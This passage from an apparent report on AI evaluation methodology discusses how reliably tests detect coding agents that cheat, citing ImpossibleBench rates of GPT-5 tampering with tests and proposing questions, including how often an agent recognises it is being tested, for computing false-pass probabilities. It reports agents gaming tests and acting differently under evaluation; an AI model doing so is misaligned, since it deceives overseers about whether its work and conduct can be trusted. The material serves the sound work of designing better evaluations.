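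Published results suggest that a rival of this kind deserves attention. In one version of ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the short problems and 76% of the tasks in large software projects. A test of twenty short problems would have missed the cheating 56% of the time, while twenty of the larger tasks would almost certainly have exposed it. The agents also had more tools in the larger projects, so length may not explain the difference. Ghosh found no sign that agents become more likely to cheat as they keep failing. A run of failed attempts predicted cheating no better than chance, and 16 of the 55 cheats came before the agent had run any test. But Ghosh limited the agents to 30 turns, too few to show what happens in tasks that take hours.

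Long tasks are hard to test in large numbers. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures this kind of cheating in long projects, has 30 tasks, ranging up to writing an operating system kernel. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that its automated audit covers very long tasks thinly, and that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well.

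### What an evaluator should report

Readers can't calculate a false-pass probability from a report that contains only the result "no tampering observed". Kaur examined nine public documents about advanced AI models and found only one measure of harmful behaviour with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how far the trials depended on one another.

That omission matters even in very large studies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used ImpossibleBench problems in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, a total that counts an agent again in each new round of the same experiment. The paper states this rule, so readers can see that 20,111 is not the number of independent trials.

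The formula suggests the following questions:

1. What exactly would have counted as a failure, and which rival was the test meant to expose?
2. How many of the tasks could have drawn out the fault, and how many of those were independent? (n)
3. How often did the same arrangement draw out the fault in a system known to have it, and did the instructions match those that customers will use? (r)
4. What share of known faults did the evaluator's method detect, and how often did it raise a false alarm? (d)
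5. Which single false assumption would have made the whole test pass, and how did the evaluator check it? (q)
6. How many times did anyone run the test, including runs that nobody reported?
7. What is the probability of a false pass against the stated rival, and against which other plausible rivals is it much higher?

Evaluators will seldom have a good estimate of q, but they can give the result for more than one value. For the targeted test, they could report that the agent did not tamper in any of 20 short, unsolvable tasks. They could then say that an agent that tampers in a fifth of such tasks would pass 1.2% of the time if it had no chance of recognising the test, or 31% of the time if it had a 30% chance. They should add that they tried no long tasks.
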